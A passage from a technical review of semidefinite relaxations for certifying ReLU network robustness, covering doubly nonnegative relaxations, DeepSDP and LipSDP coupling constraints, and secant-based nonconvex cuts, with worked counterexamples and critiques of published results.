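For the neuron with input in [−4, 1], the limit on z at x = 0 therefore falls from 1 to 0.8, the lowest value any convex relaxation of this neuron can reach. Similar arguments show that the doubly nonnegative relaxation implies the squared bounds and is exact for stable neurons, so it is at least as tight as the layer relaxation on a network with one hidden layer. The argument does not extend to deeper layers unless one lists upper bounds on the hidden activations.

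These constraints make the problem much larger. On the 6×100 digit network, which has 784 pixels and 500 hidden neurons, the formulation has two variables for each pixel and each neuron, plus two slacks for each pixel. With the leading 1, the lifted matrix has 4,137 rows, compared with 1,285 in the base relaxation. Its distinct entries, about 8.6 million in total, must all be nonnegative.

The matrix can be smaller because every slack and negative part is a linear function of the pixels and activations. A relaxation that represents each pixel by its distances from its two bounds can keep the 1,285 rows and impose the products as about 3.3 million linear inequalities. Many of these involve layers that are not adjacent, so the full relaxation cannot be split into one small matrix for each pair of layers. Keeping only products within a layer or between neighbouring layers would preserve the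 split but give a looser bound.

### Tests on small random networks

Brown and colleagues tested the relaxation on the same 100 random networks they used to compare the base relaxation with and without the triangle inequality. Each network had two inputs and 10 hidden neurons. They drew the weights and biases uniformly between −1 and 1 and let both inputs range over [−1, 0.1]. They then removed one group of constraints at a time and measured the error relative to the true minimum.

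| Relaxation | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Full doubly nonnegative relaxation | Often zero |
| Without the linear input equations | Smallest increase, sometimes still zero |
| Without the squared network equations | 63 to 40,000 |
| Without nonnegative entries | 243 to 51,000 |

An error of 243 means that the bound missed the true minimum by 243 times the minimum's size. Such bounds are useless, but we can't tell from them how much nonnegativity would add to a relaxation that people use. The stripped-down versions also lacked the bound constraints that practical relaxations include.

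A single neuron z = max(0, p) with p in [−1, 0.1] shows how much those bounds matter. Suppose p equals M or −M with equal probability, for some large M. The slacks 0.1 − p and p + 1 then average 0.1 and 1, and the ReLU equation holds in both cases, but the average output is M/2, which grows without limit as M increases. Requiring the product of the two slacks to have a nonnegative average excludes this mixture, because that average is negative. This requirement is the squared bound on the pixel, which the base relaxation imposes directly.

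A similar mixture drives the minimum to minus infinity in any test network where some hidden neuron has a negative output weight. Removing the squared network equations has the same effect, because without them nothing ties a neuron's output to its input in each run. The finite errors in the table therefore probably reflect where the solver stopped, and the difference between 40,000 and 51,000 has no clear meaning.

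The comparison with published relaxations is more relevant because those versions included their usual bounds. The doubly nonnegative relaxation was typically the tightest and often exact. The layer relaxation and the verifier of Fazlyab and colleagues were also exact on some networks, but their median gaps, and that of the base relaxation, were orders of magnitude larger than the doubly nonnegative relaxation's.

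However, this comparison may exaggerate the advantage. Brown and colleagues rewrite the earlier relaxations with separate variables for z and s, but without the squared network equations. The rewritten versions are weaker than the originals, although Brown and colleagues call them equivalent. The original base relaxation uses z − x in place of s, so s = z − x holds in every run. For example, if a neuron with input bounds [−1, 1] receives 0 in every run, the original ReLU equation forces its output to be 0. In the rewritten version, z can be 1 and s 0 in half the runs, and the reverse in the other half, which satisfies the constraints and gives z an average of 0.5. They do not state which version they used in the experiments.

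A lifted matrix of rank one guarantees that the relaxation is exact, but solutions of higher rank can also be exact. Brown and colleagues built a network with three hidden layers whose output has the same minimum, −2, at all four corners of a square input region. The solver returned −2.0002 and a matrix that factors, up to small numerical errors, into four nonnegative vectors, one for each corner. The relaxation is exact even though its solution has rank four. Finding such a factorisation proves exactness, but an exact relaxation may also return a solution that has none.

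### What DeepSDP says about two neurons

The verifier of Fazlyab and colleagues, known as DeepSDP, contains a weaker form of the same idea. Its coupling constraint relies on the fact that any chord between two points on the ReLU graph has a slope between 0 and 1. For two neurons this means (z_2 − z_1)(s_2 − s_1) ≤ 0, which the ReLU equations reduce to

z_1 s_2 + z_2 s_1 ≥ 0.

DeepSDP can impose this constraint on any two neurons, including neurons in different layers, so Fazlyab and colleagues expect it to help most in deep networks. The 500 hidden neurons of the 6×100 network form 124,750 pairs. If two neurons are both always active or both always inactive, the chord has a slope of exactly 1 or 0, respectively, so the constraint holds with equality and its multiplier may have either sign.

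Brown and colleagues justify splitting this sum into z_1 s_2 ≥ 0 and z_2 s_1 ≥ 0 by arguing that either the output or the slack of each neuron must be zero. This is true in a single run of the network, but the relaxation imposes zs = 0 only on average. The following mixture of two equally likely runs separates the two versions:

| Quantity | Run A | Run B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| z_1 | 0.683 | −0.183 | 0.250 |
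| s_1 | 0.183 | 0.683 | 0.433 |
| z_2 | 0.683 | 0.183 | 0.433 |
| s_2 | −0.183 | 0.683 | 0.250 |
| z_1 s_1 | 1/8 | −1/8 | 0 |
| z_2 s_2 | −1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| z_1 s_2 | −1/8 | −1/8 | −1/8 |
| z_2 s_1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

All four variables are nonnegative on average, both ReLU equations hold on average, and the inputs z − s stay within [−1, 1] in both runs. The two cross products add up to zero, so DeepSDP permits the mixture. The doubly nonnegative relaxation excludes it because the average of z_1 s_2 is negative. DeepSDP also places no constraint on the signs of z_1 z_2 and s_1 s_2. If Brown and colleagues used the two separate constraints in their tests, that choice would have made DeepSDP look tighter than it is, although their rewriting may have weakened it in other ways.

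The difference is also visible in the multipliers. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023) writes DeepSDP's coupling constraints with one nonnegative weight for each pair of neurons, which both cross products must share. In the doubly nonnegative relaxation, each product has its own weight. A certificate becomes an identity of the form

f − γ_SDP = (multiples of the equations) + (a quadratic that is never negative) + Σ N_ij v_i v_j,

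where every weight N_ij is nonnegative. The last sum is nonnegative on any true run because all the variables v_i are.

The two final terms form a copositive quadratic, meaning one that is nonnegative whenever its variables are. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses copositive matrices to describe every quadratic constraint that a layer of ReLUs satisfies. It proves that only one other function satisfies all of them, a flipped ReLU that quadratic forms cannot distinguish from the original. Checking copositivity is intractable too, so the paper also replaces each copositive matrix with the sum of a semidefinite matrix and a nonnegative one. In its recurrent network examples, the larger set of constraints can give tighter bounds than earlier sets.

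### When DeepSDP needs no coupling constraints

*Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* gives conditions under which DeepSDP is exact without coupling constraints. They cover three cases, all with a single layer of ReLUs:

| Network and input set | Stated condition for exactness |
|---|---|
| One neuron, input in an interval | The midpoint of the neuron's input range, including its bias, is at least zero |
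| One layer, input in a ball | None |
| One layer, input in a box | Each neuron reads one input with weight 1 |

The one-neuron condition follows from the earlier limit on a neuron's output, z ≤ (x + √P[x²])/2. The squared bound gives P[x²] ≤ (l + u)x − lu. If the midpoint is nonnegative, the right-hand side is largest at x = u, where it equals u². The output therefore cannot exceed (u + u)/2 = u, which is the true maximum. The true minimum follows from z ≥ 0 and z ≥ x.

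The relaxation is exact here only for the range of the output. For an input in [−1, 4], it gives the correct maximum of 4 but still permits z = 1 at x = 0, so an objective that also depends on x can have a gap. The result is therefore compatible with Batten and colleagues' observation that the base relaxation is inexact for every neuron whose input can vary.

The claim about balls is false. In one dimension, a ball is an interval, so the neuron with input in [−4, 1] is a counterexample because its true maximum is 1, but the relaxation gives 25/24. The proof fails because it writes the inputs as combinations of the neuron outputs, with coefficients that depend on those outputs, and then changes the outputs while keeping the coefficients fixed.

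The relaxation can still be loose when the input set is a ball centred at zero. One example has six neurons with zero bias, whose unit weight vectors form three opposite pairs along directions 120 degrees apart in the plane. The input lies in the unit disc, and the goal is to maximise the sum of the six outputs. Each pair contributes the absolute value of the input along its direction, so the true maximum is 2. The relaxation limits only the average squared length of the input, which can be spread evenly so that the mean square is 1/2 in every direction. All six outputs can then reach √(1/2)/2 at once, for a total of about 2.12.

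Coupling constraints do not remove this false solution, because every product of two outputs, of two slacks, or of an output and a slack is already nonnegative on average in it. The example therefore also shows a limit of the doubly nonnegative approach, which cannot close a gap that arises without negative products.

The box result holds if each neuron also satisfies the midpoint condition. The theorem omits this condition, but its proof relies on it and the paper's conclusion mentions it. Each neuron takes a different input, so the neurons do not interact, and it is unsurprising that coupling constraints are unnecessary. The valid results therefore have little bearing on a trained network, where every first-layer neuron usually takes all the pixels as input.

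### A coupling constraint that does not hold

A redundant constraint must hold on every run of the network, or the certificate may be false. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) used a constraint that breaks this rule, though it looks almost the same as DeepSDP's. The paper introduced LipSDP, which bounds a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. The most accurate version of LipSDP couples pairs of neurons.

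DeepSDP compares two neurons in the same run, whereas a Lipschitz bound compares two runs. Let Δx_i and Δz_i be the changes in neuron i's input and output between the runs. The coupled version of LipSDP relies on

(Δz_2 − Δz_1)(Δz_2 − Δz_1 − (Δx_2 − Δx_1)) ≤ 0.

Suppose the first neuron's input rises from 0 to 1 and the second's rises from −2 to −1. Both inputs change by 1, but the first output changes by 1 and the second stays at 0. The left-hand side is then (−1)(−1 − 0) = 1, which violates the constraint. Each neuron's chord has a slope between 0 and 1, but the two slopes can differ, so the difference between the neurons need not satisfy the same limits.

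*Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) demonstrated the consequence with a network that approximates a cosine. The true Lipschitz constant is about 1, yet the coupled version of LipSDP accepted arbitrarily small values as upper bounds. Removing the coupling and using a diagonal matrix of multipliers, one per neuron, corrects the error. *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks* (2022) confirms both the error and the correction, and *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses diagonal multipliers to avoid the counterexamples.

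The error does not affect DeepSDP, whose coupling constraint is valid. It shows why one should check a proposed cut on actual runs of the network before measuring how much it tightens the bound. An invalid cut can look very effective because it may remove real as well as false behaviour of the network.

### Two columns instead of a full matrix

The doubly nonnegative relaxation is too large for standard solvers on networks of practical size. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, try to avoid storing the full matrix by writing it as P = YYᵀ, where Y has as many rows as P but only two columns. A matrix of this form is always positive semidefinite, so the solver only has to enforce the linear equations and the nonnegative entries. For the 4,137-row matrix of the 6×100 network, Y would have 8,274 numbers instead of about 8.6 million.

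This substitution makes the problem nonconvex, so a solver may stop at a local optimum, which can make verification unsound. The relaxation's minimum is a lower bound on the true worst case, but a suboptimal feasible matrix gives a higher value, which may exceed the true worst case. If the relaxation's minimum is −0.2, the true worst case is −0.1 and the solver stops at 0.3, the positive value does not certify safety.

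Multipliers can prove that a solution is globally optimal. They combine the objective and the constraints into a certificate matrix S, which must satisfy three conditions:

- S is positive semidefinite.
- SY = 0, which expresses that Y is a stationary point.
- A nonnegativity constraint has a nonzero multiplier only if the corresponding entry of YYᵀ is zero.

Earlier low-rank methods for the base relaxation could compute S from a linear system because, under a suitable condition, only one set of multipliers satisfies the stationarity equations. The multipliers are no longer unique when every pairwise product must be nonnegative. If a neuron is inactive and its row of Y is zero, every product with that neuron's output is zero, so thousands of constraints can hold with equality on a row with only two entries. Many sets of multipliers then satisfy the equations, and the solver may return one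 that gives S a negative eigenvalue even though another would certify the solution.

Zhang and colleagues therefore search all valid sets for the one that maximizes the smallest eigenvalue of S. If this maximum is nonnegative, Y gives the relaxation's global minimum. If it is negative, Y is not optimal, provided a standard regularity condition holds. Since solvers satisfy the equations only approximately, the search allows small errors in the second and third conditions.

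They tested the method on random, untrained networks with two inputs, starting with the architecture that Brown and colleagues used. They then varied the width of networks with one hidden layer and the depth of networks with four neurons per hidden layer, using 100 networks for each architecture. The base relaxation became looser as the networks grew. The doubly nonnegative relaxation was exact in all but two instances, and the two-column method recovered that relaxation's optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the architecture.

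The paper also reports a 95% success rate for the first architecture but describes success in two ways. In a figure caption, it means that the bound matched the exact mixed-integer answer, while in the text it means that the method found the relaxation's global optimum. The two are nearly the same here because the relaxation was almost always exact. No suboptimal solution passed the certificate check. In 0.075% of cases, the bound matched the exact answer but the check could not confirm it because the solver ran out of time.

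The search for multipliers is a semidefinite program with a matrix as large as the original one. A user who can solve it could also solve the doubly nonnegative relaxation directly, so the complete method does not yet avoid the most computationally demanding step. Zhang and colleagues describe using a standard solver for this step as a way to validate the certificate. They note that the search can stop as soon as it finds any suitable multipliers, and they leave a faster search to future work.

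The timing comparison covers only the two-column solve. It uses artificial networks with all weights set to 1, all biases set to 0 and a single permitted input, so there is no range of inputs to verify. The two-column method was slower on the smallest networks but scaled much better. The direct solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 inputs, 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons and 11 outputs, or 143 units. The 6×100 network has 1,284 pixels and hidden neurons. It is not known whether the doubly nonnegative relaxation stays nearly exact on trained networks of that size.

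## Nonconvex cuts built from secant lines

In the example with six neurons and a disc of inputs, a gap remained even though every pairwise product was already nonnegative. Ma and Sojoudi had concluded that product constraints could not help, so they try to restore the condition that the relaxation drops, X − xxᵀ ⪯ 0, where x again holds all the network variables and X holds their products. Every true run of the network satisfies this condition, but the set of points that satisfy it is not convex. Ma and Sojoudi call a valid constraint of this kind a nonconvex cut.

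A convex solver cannot impose such a cut directly, so Ma and Sojoudi approximate it with straight lines. They take this technique from general quadratic optimisation, where Saxena, Bonami and Lee (2008) developed it in *Convex Relaxations of Non-Convex Mixed Integer Quadratically Constrained Programs*.

### Choosing a direction

The first step reduces the matrix condition to a condition on two numbers. A direction φ is a vector with one weight for each network variable. Define

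t = φᵀx and s = φᵀXφ.

On a true run, s equals t². The relaxation keeps s ≥ t² and drops s ≤ t².

If we read the relaxed solution as a mixture of runs, X − xxᵀ is the covariance matrix of the network variables over the mixture, and s − t² is the variance of φᵀx. A direction φ is useful only if this variance is positive, meaning that φᵀx varies between runs in the mixture. The eigenvectors of X − xxᵀ are a natural choice. The variance along a unit eigenvector equals its eigenvalue, and the variance is greatest along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

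A set of perpendicular directions, one per variable, is enough to restore the whole dropped condition, because if the variance is zero along all of them, the runs are identical and P has rank one. Saxena and colleagues note that any such set would work in principle, but that the eigenvectors achieve the largest single violation at the current solution.

Ma and Sojoudi's algorithm has a sign reversed. It uses the positive eigenvalues of xxᵀ − X, but this matrix has none because the relaxation requires X − xxᵀ ⪰ 0, so the algorithm as written would never find a direction. Saxena and colleagues use X − xxᵀ, which also appears in the inequality that Ma and Sojoudi set out to enforce.

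A smaller variance helps because it lowers the limit on a neuron's output. If v is the variance of the neuron's input x over the mixture, the earlier limit from the spherical cap becomes

z ≤ (x + √(x² + v)) / 2.

At x = 0, the limit is √v / 2, so reducing the variance v from 4 to 1 lowers the limit from 1 to 0.5. Ma and Sojoudi make the same argument with vectors, showing that the limit shrinks as the input's vector turns towards the unit vector e.

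### Replacing the square by secants

Suppose that t lies between l and u on every run. The straight line through the points (l, l²) and (u, u²), called a secant, lies above the parabola between them. It gives the valid linear constraint

s ≤ (l + u)t − lu.

The secant constraint is the squared bound of the base relaxation when φ picks out a single activation, and the squared bound on a neuron's input when φ contains that neuron's incoming weights. In general, it is a product constraint, because it comes from multiplying t − l ≥ 0 by u − t ≥ 0. Unlike in the earlier product constraints, the direction depends on the current solution.

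For the neuron with input x in [−4, 1], the base relaxation allows x = 0 and z = 1 through an equal mixture of two runs, (x, z) = (2, 2) and (−2, 0). The covariance matrix of x and z has rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), and its only eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue points along (2, 1), which gives the quantity t = 2x + z. This equals 6 in the first run and −4 in the second, so its average is 1 and its average square, s, is 26. Over the whole base relaxation, the average of t ranges from −8 to 3. The secant for this range gives s ≤ 24 − 5t, which limits s to 19 when the average of t is 1, so it removes the false point. This cut lowers the limit on z at x = 0 from 1 to about 0.885. The triangle inequality lowers this limit to 0.8 with a single linear constraint and no search for a direction.

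The secant overshoots the parabola by (t − l)(u − t), which is largest in the middle of the range, where it equals (u − l)²/4. Dividing the range into pieces and drawing a secant over each one reduces the overshoot. For the range [0, 1], the limits are:

| Pieces | Limit on s | Largest overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| One | s ≤ t | 1/4 |
| Two | s ≤ t/2 if t ≤ 1/2, and s ≤ 3t/2 − 1/2 if t ≥ 1/2 | 1/16 |

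With q equal pieces, the largest overshoot is (u − l)²/(4q²), which approaches zero as q grows.

Ma and Sojoudi use equal pieces because they minimise the total area between the secants and the parabola. However, a cut needs to remove one particular solution, and the total area does not determine whether it can. For example, two equal pieces do not exclude a solution with t = 1/4 and s = 0.1, because the first piece allows s up to 0.125 at that t. Splitting the range at t = 1/4 excludes it, because both secants meet the parabola there and allow only s = 0.0625. Saxena and colleagues split at the current value of t for their two-piece cuts, so neither piece contains a solution with positive variance along φ. With equal pieces, excluding every solution with variance λ requires pieces narrower than 2√λ, so smaller variances need more pieces.

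### Why the pieces alone add nothing

The two-piece limit is nonconvex because it applies one of two lines, depending on t. A semidefinite program can use only the convex constraints that the limit implies, which are those that hold on every mixture of points from the two pieces.

For the range [0, 1], the first piece contains the point t = 0, s = 0 and the second contains t = 1, s = 1. Their equal mixture, t = 1/2, s = 1/2, lies on the single secant s = t, and other mixtures fill the rest of the line between them. The convex hull of the pieces is therefore the region between the parabola and the single secant, the same as without any division. Adding more pieces would not change this, because the endpoints always remain. Lan and colleagues derive the same hull for a general range and use the single secant in a later method.

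Other constraints can rule out one of the endpoints. Burer and Saxena (2009), in *Old Wine in a New Bottle*, demonstrate this with a small problem that has three variables between 0 and 4:

minimise y_1 + y_2 + y_3 − (y_1² + y_2² + y_3²)/2, subject to 2y_1 + 3y_2 + 4y_3 ≤ 35.

The semidefinite relaxation with squared bounds returns y = (4, 4, 3.75) and P[y_3²] = 15. Since 3.75² = 14.0625, y_3 has a variance of 0.9375, and the other two variables have zero variance. The single secant over [0, 4] requires P[y_3²] ≤ 4P[y_3] = 15, which the solution satisfies with equality.

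This solution is a mixture of y = (4, 4, 4), with weight 15/16, and y = (4, 4, 0), with weight 1/16. Both points satisfy the bounds, so no constraint that follows from the bounds alone can exclude the mixture. But the first point violates the linear constraint, because 8 + 12 + 16 = 36.

Splitting the range of y_3 at 2 makes it possible to use this violation. The pieces require P[y_3²] ≤ 2P[y_3] for y_3 between 0 and 2, and P[y_3²] ≤ 6P[y_3] − 8 for y_3 between 2 and 4. Adding suitable multiples of the constraints in each piece gives the same inequality:

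| Piece | Constraints and multipliers |
|---|---|
| y_3 from 0 to 2 | 15 × (2P[y_3] − P[y_3²]) + 16 × (4 − P[y_1]) + 24 × (4 − P[y_2]) + 28 × P[y_3] ≥ 0 |
| y_3 from 2 to 4 | 15 × (6P[y_3] − P[y_3²] − 8) + 8 × (35 − 2P[y_1] − 3P[y_2] − 4P[y_3]) ≥ 0 |

Both sums simplify to

160 − 16P[y_1] − 24P[y_2] + 58P[y_3] − 15P[y_3²] ≥ 0.

Every feasible point lies in one of the pieces, so the inequality is valid. At the relaxed solution, the left-hand side is −7.5, so the inequality cuts off that solution. Burer and Saxena give this cut in rescaled form. In the experiments of Saxena and colleagues, repeated cuts of this type closed 99.46% of the gap on the problem in under a second, while semidefiniteness alone closed none of it.

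A product constraint would have removed the same solution with less work. Multiplying the slack of the linear constraint by y_3 ≥ 0 gives a quantity that must be nonnegative, but its average over the mixture is −3.75. The method of pieces avoids having to guess which two inequalities to multiply, but it requires a search instead.

### The linear program that finds a cut

Finding the multipliers is itself a linear program, which the literature calls the cut-generating linear program. Let χ be a vector containing the entries of x and X, and let χ* be its value at the current solution. Write the linear constraints of the relaxation as Aχ ≥ b and the additional constraints of piece q as D_qχ ≥ d_q. The unknowns are a cut αᵀχ ≥ β and two sets of nonnegative multipliers, μ_q and ν_q, for each piece:

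minimise αᵀχ* − β, subject to

α = Aᵀμ_q + D_qᵀν_q and β ≤ bᵀμ_q + d_qᵀν_q for every piece q.

The constraints require the same cut to follow from every piece, though the multipliers may differ between pieces. Another condition fixes a weighted sum of the multipliers at 1. Without it, scaling up any successful cut would make the objective arbitrarily negative.

A negative optimal value means that the current solution violates the cut, so adding the cut removes it. If the optimal value is zero or positive, the current solution is a mixture of points that satisfy the linear constraints within the pieces, and that direction and division yield no cut. Another direction or finer pieces may still produce one. The size of a negative value is hard to interpret because it depends on the scaling of the weighted sum.

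The linear program cannot include the full semidefinite condition, because that condition is equivalent to infinitely many linear inequalities. Saxena and colleagues therefore use a linear outer approximation and update it as the solution changes. The condition P ⪰ 0 remains nonlinear after lifting, although Ma and Sojoudi say that every constraint becomes linear and that A therefore represents the whole relaxation. Their cuts are still valid if A omits P ⪰ 0, but the linear program may then miss cuts that it could find with the condition included.

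Their program also differs from that of Saxena and colleagues in requiring only α ≥ Aᵀμ_q + D_qᵀν_q instead of equality. The resulting cut is valid if every entry of χ is nonnegative on true runs, which holds when the inputs are nonnegative. But the inequality implicitly adds the constraint that every pairwise product is nonnegative. If the experiments used the inequality, some of the improvement may have come from these product constraints rather than the secants.

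### Evidence from general quadratic problems

Saxena and colleagues measured how much each ingredient adds on 129 optimisation problems from a public library, each with at most 50 variables. Their starting relaxation already included all products of bounds, and they allowed one hour per problem. The problems do not involve neural networks, but the experiment separates the effects of the ingredients more clearly than any neural network experiment with these cuts.

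| Constraints added to the products of bounds | Average gap closed |
|---|---|
| Semidefiniteness | 24.80% |
| Semidefiniteness and single secants | 44.40% |
| Semidefiniteness and two-piece cuts | 76.49% |
| The same, with additional narrow directions | 80.86% |
| Two-piece cuts without semidefiniteness | 41.54% |

Because the single secants and the two-piece cuts used eigenvectors in the same way, the difference of 32 percentage points between them comes mainly from combining the pieces with the other constraints of each problem. Semidefiniteness was still important, since without it the two-piece cuts closed little more than half as much of the gap.

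The fourth row follows from the formula for the overshoot. A secant over a wide range is loose, so Saxena and colleagues searched for combinations of eigenvectors along which the range of t was narrow. This search, a mixed-integer program, raised the average by about four points. Ma and Sojoudi use only the eigenvectors themselves.

Semidefiniteness and products of bounds already closed about 95% of the gap on 42 random problems that had only bound constraints. In a neural network, the ReLU constraints link every layer to the next, so there is more information to combine across the pieces.

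The extra tightness took much more time to achieve. Runs with semidefiniteness alone took less than a second on most of the 129 problems, while about 30 of the runs with two-piece cuts used the full hour.

### The algorithm and its guarantees

Ma and Sojoudi apply these steps to the base relaxation. For each wrong label, their algorithm works as follows, with the sign corrected:

1. Solve the base relaxation.
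2. Compute the eigenvectors of X − xxᵀ whose eigenvalues exceed a chosen threshold.
3. For each eigenvector φ, find the lowest and highest values of φᵀx in the relaxation by solving two more semidefinite programs.
4. Divide this range into equal pieces and solve the cut-generating linear program. Keep the cut if the optimal value is negative.
5. Add the new cuts to those from earlier rounds, solve the relaxation again, and return to step 2 until the permitted number of rounds is reached.

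The algorithm keeps all earlier cuts, so no round can worsen the bound, as Ma and Sojoudi prove in Theorem 2. They also give two conditions, either of which is meant to guarantee a strict improvement whenever a new cut removes the current solution.

The first condition is that the lifted matrix maps the objective vector to zero. Ma and Sojoudi argue that large networks often satisfy it because they have so many variables. But one entry of the resulting vector is the objective value, so the condition can hold only if the relaxation's bound is zero. It therefore does not hold for a typical uncertified image, whose bound is negative.

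The second condition is infinitely many pieces, which make the secants follow the parabola exactly. Ma and Sojoudi conclude that every eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue then produces a cut. This conclusion is too strong, because a valid cut must keep every true run and therefore every mixture of true runs. The relaxed solution in Brown and colleagues' four-corner network is a mixture of four true runs. Its covariance matrix has positive eigenvalues, but no valid cut can remove the solution, however many pieces the algorithm uses.

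That example needs no cut because the bound is already exact. But Ma and Sojoudi use the same reasoning to prove in Lemma 2 that the bound converges to the true worst case as the numbers of rounds and pieces both go to infinity, with the eigenvalue threshold set to zero. Their proof does not rule out that the algorithm stops finding cuts while the bound is still loose.

Saxena and colleagues prove a more reliable result for bounded problems. Their procedure uses mutually perpendicular directions, one per variable. It imposes s ≤ t² along the first direction and replaces the feasible set with its convex hull, then repeats this along each remaining direction, starting each time from the new set. After the last direction, the relaxation is exact. However, each step requires the complete convex hull, and they think even one step is probably NP-hard. Neither paper guarantees that the gap closes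 with finitely many pieces and rounds.

### Why a penalty did not work

One could penalise the variance in the objective instead of adding cuts. In the minimisation form, the objective becomes cᵀx_L + c_0 plus the sum of s − t² over several directions. This raises the objective for mixtures of different runs but leaves it unchanged for true runs, which have zero variance.

Ma and Sojoudi reject this version for two reasons, only the second of which is correct. They argue that the penalised problem might no longer give a valid bound, but every true run remains feasible with its original score, so the minimum cannot exceed the true worst case. They also argue that the term −t² makes the minimisation nonconvex, so a solver may stop at a local minimum, which is not a valid certificate.

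Ma and Sojoudi also test a method from *Enhancing Semidefinite Relaxation for Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programming via Penalty Methods* (Luo, Bai and Peng, 2019), which solves a sequence of semidefinite programs. The method penalises the square root of the variance along a single direction, the objective vector c. Ma and Sojoudi's formula again reverses the sign, so the quantity under the square root is never positive.

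The method has so little effect because it penalises variation in only one direction, c, which corresponds to the final safety score. The false runs in a mixture can all produce the same unsafe score, which makes the variance along c, and therefore the penalty, zero. Ma and Sojoudi expect this to be common because the relaxed solution usually has low rank and therefore varies in few directions.

### Five flowers per network

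Ma and Sojoudi tested their algorithm on the Iris data set, where the task is to identify a flower as one of three species from four measurements. They allowed ten rounds of cuts, and set the radius to 0.15 for the networks with 5 and 10 hidden layers and 0.075 for those with 15.

Ma and Sojoudi report their results as percentages, but they appear to have tested five flowers per network. They plot bounds for five data points per network, list five running times, and report only multiples of 20%. The table therefore converts the percentages to counts out of five.

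| Hidden layers | Pieces | Certified, base relaxation | Certified, secant cuts | Certified, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 15 | 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 15 | 20 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

With 10 hidden layers, the cuts raised certification from none of the five flowers to four (0% to 80%). The base relaxation had failed on those four even though they were safe, so the cuts clearly removed false behaviour there. But five flowers are too few to estimate a success rate. If they were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 28% to 99%.

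With 15 hidden layers, the certification rate was 60% with 5 pieces and 100% with 20, a difference of two flowers. Ma and Sojoudi attribute the increase to the finer division, which is plausible because narrower pieces exclude more solutions. But the two rows may not use the same network or the same flowers. Ma and Sojoudi refer to two networks, and even the base relaxation, which uses no pieces, gives different solutions in the two rows.

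The base relaxation may also have been weaker than usual. Ma and Sojoudi's formulation includes bounds on every layer, but they say that only the input bounds are known in advance. If they left out the bounds on hidden layers, interval arithmetic might have given part of the same improvement with almost no computation. They also did not include the triangle inequality, which linear programming verifiers already used and which Batten and colleagues added to the semidefinite relaxation in 2021.

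### The trace gap

Along with certification, Ma and Sojoudi report the trace gap, the sum of the diagonal entries of X minus the squared length of x. It equals the total variance of the network variables over the mixture and is zero exactly when the lifted matrix has rank one. They use it in place of rank because a numerical solution usually has many tiny eigenvalues, and it is unclear which to count.

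| Hidden layers and pieces | Base relaxation | Secant cuts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, 20 pieces | 0.0000005 | 0.0000005 | 0.48 |
| 10 layers, 5 pieces | 31.15 | 27.09 | 20.42 |
| 15 layers, 5 pieces | 491.71 | 61.10 | 228.68 |
| 15 layers, 20 pieces | 513.71 | 70.05 | 198.79 |

With 10 hidden layers, the secant cuts certified four flowers and the penalty certified none, even though the penalty gave a smaller trace gap. The trace gap adds up the variance in all directions, including those that do not affect the safety measure, and the penalty seems to have reduced variance mostly in those directions. The bound can also be exact when the trace gap is positive, as in the four-corner network. The trace gap therefore indicates how far a solution is from a single run but does not measure the relaxation gap.

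### The time needed to find cuts

For the network with 10 hidden layers, the algorithm took 143 to 166 seconds per flower. The cut-generating linear programs took 85 to 100 seconds of this, or about 60% in every case. Most of the rest presumably went to semidefinite programs. In each round, the algorithm solves two of these per direction and one more to update the bound.

Ma and Sojoudi argue that linear programs scale better than semidefinite ones, and that a specialised solver could exploit the many zeros in the constraints. Saxena and colleagues had already reduced the work by leaving out every product constraint that did not hold with equality at the current solution, and restoring it only if the linear program needed it.

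The linear program still grows quickly with the network, because α has one entry for each variable and each distinct product. For the 6×100 digit network, α has about 826,000 entries. Each piece adds one equation per entry, so five pieces require more than four million equations. The algorithm solves a separate program for each direction in each round. Lan and colleagues list the method among those that tighten the base relaxation but scale poorly to larger networks.

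## Nonlinear constraints, eigenvector cuts and branching

The secant cuts of Ma and Sojoudi require a new search for directions after every solve, which takes too long on digit networks. Two 2023 methods by Lan and colleagues set the directions in advance, using the network's weights and activation bounds. Both start from the layer relaxation and try to restore the dropped rank condition in each of its small matrices. The iterative method places one nonlinear constraint on each matrix and handles it by solving a series of convex problems. The branching method adds one linear cut per neuron and then splits the problem into cases.

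### One constraint per layer

Let y_i be the first column of P_i, which holds the averages of 1, x_i and x_{i+1}. The iterative method chooses a vector v_i for each layer and requires

v_iᵀ(P_i − y_i y_iᵀ)v_i = 0.

If we read P_i as a mixture of runs, the left-hand side is the variance of q_i = v_iᵀ(1, x_i, x_{i+1}). The constraint therefore forces q_i to be the same in every run.

The vectors come from the always-active neurons. For such a neuron j in layer i + 1, the expression (W_i x_i + b_i − x_{i+1})_j is zero on every true run. The algorithm adds up these expressions over all always-active neurons in the layer and then adds one more term:

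- In every layer but the last, it adds a constant δ_i, so q_i = δ_i on every true run. The experiments use δ_i = 1.
- In the last layer, it adds the score cᵀx_L, so q_{L−1} = cᵀx_L on every true run.

Without these constraints, an always-active neuron's output can differ from its input in individual runs, because the triangle inequality only makes their averages equal. Suppose the input is 0 in half the runs and 1 in the other half. The layer relaxation allows an output of 0.5 in every run, which hides the input's variation from the next layer. If this is the layer's only always-active neuron, the new constraint excludes that solution.

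Only the last of these constraints is nonconvex, though Lan and colleagues treat them all as nonconvex. In the earlier layers, the average of q_i already equals δ_i, so the constraint reduces to v_iᵀP_iv_i = δ_i², which is linear in P_i. One could add it to the layer relaxation without iteration.

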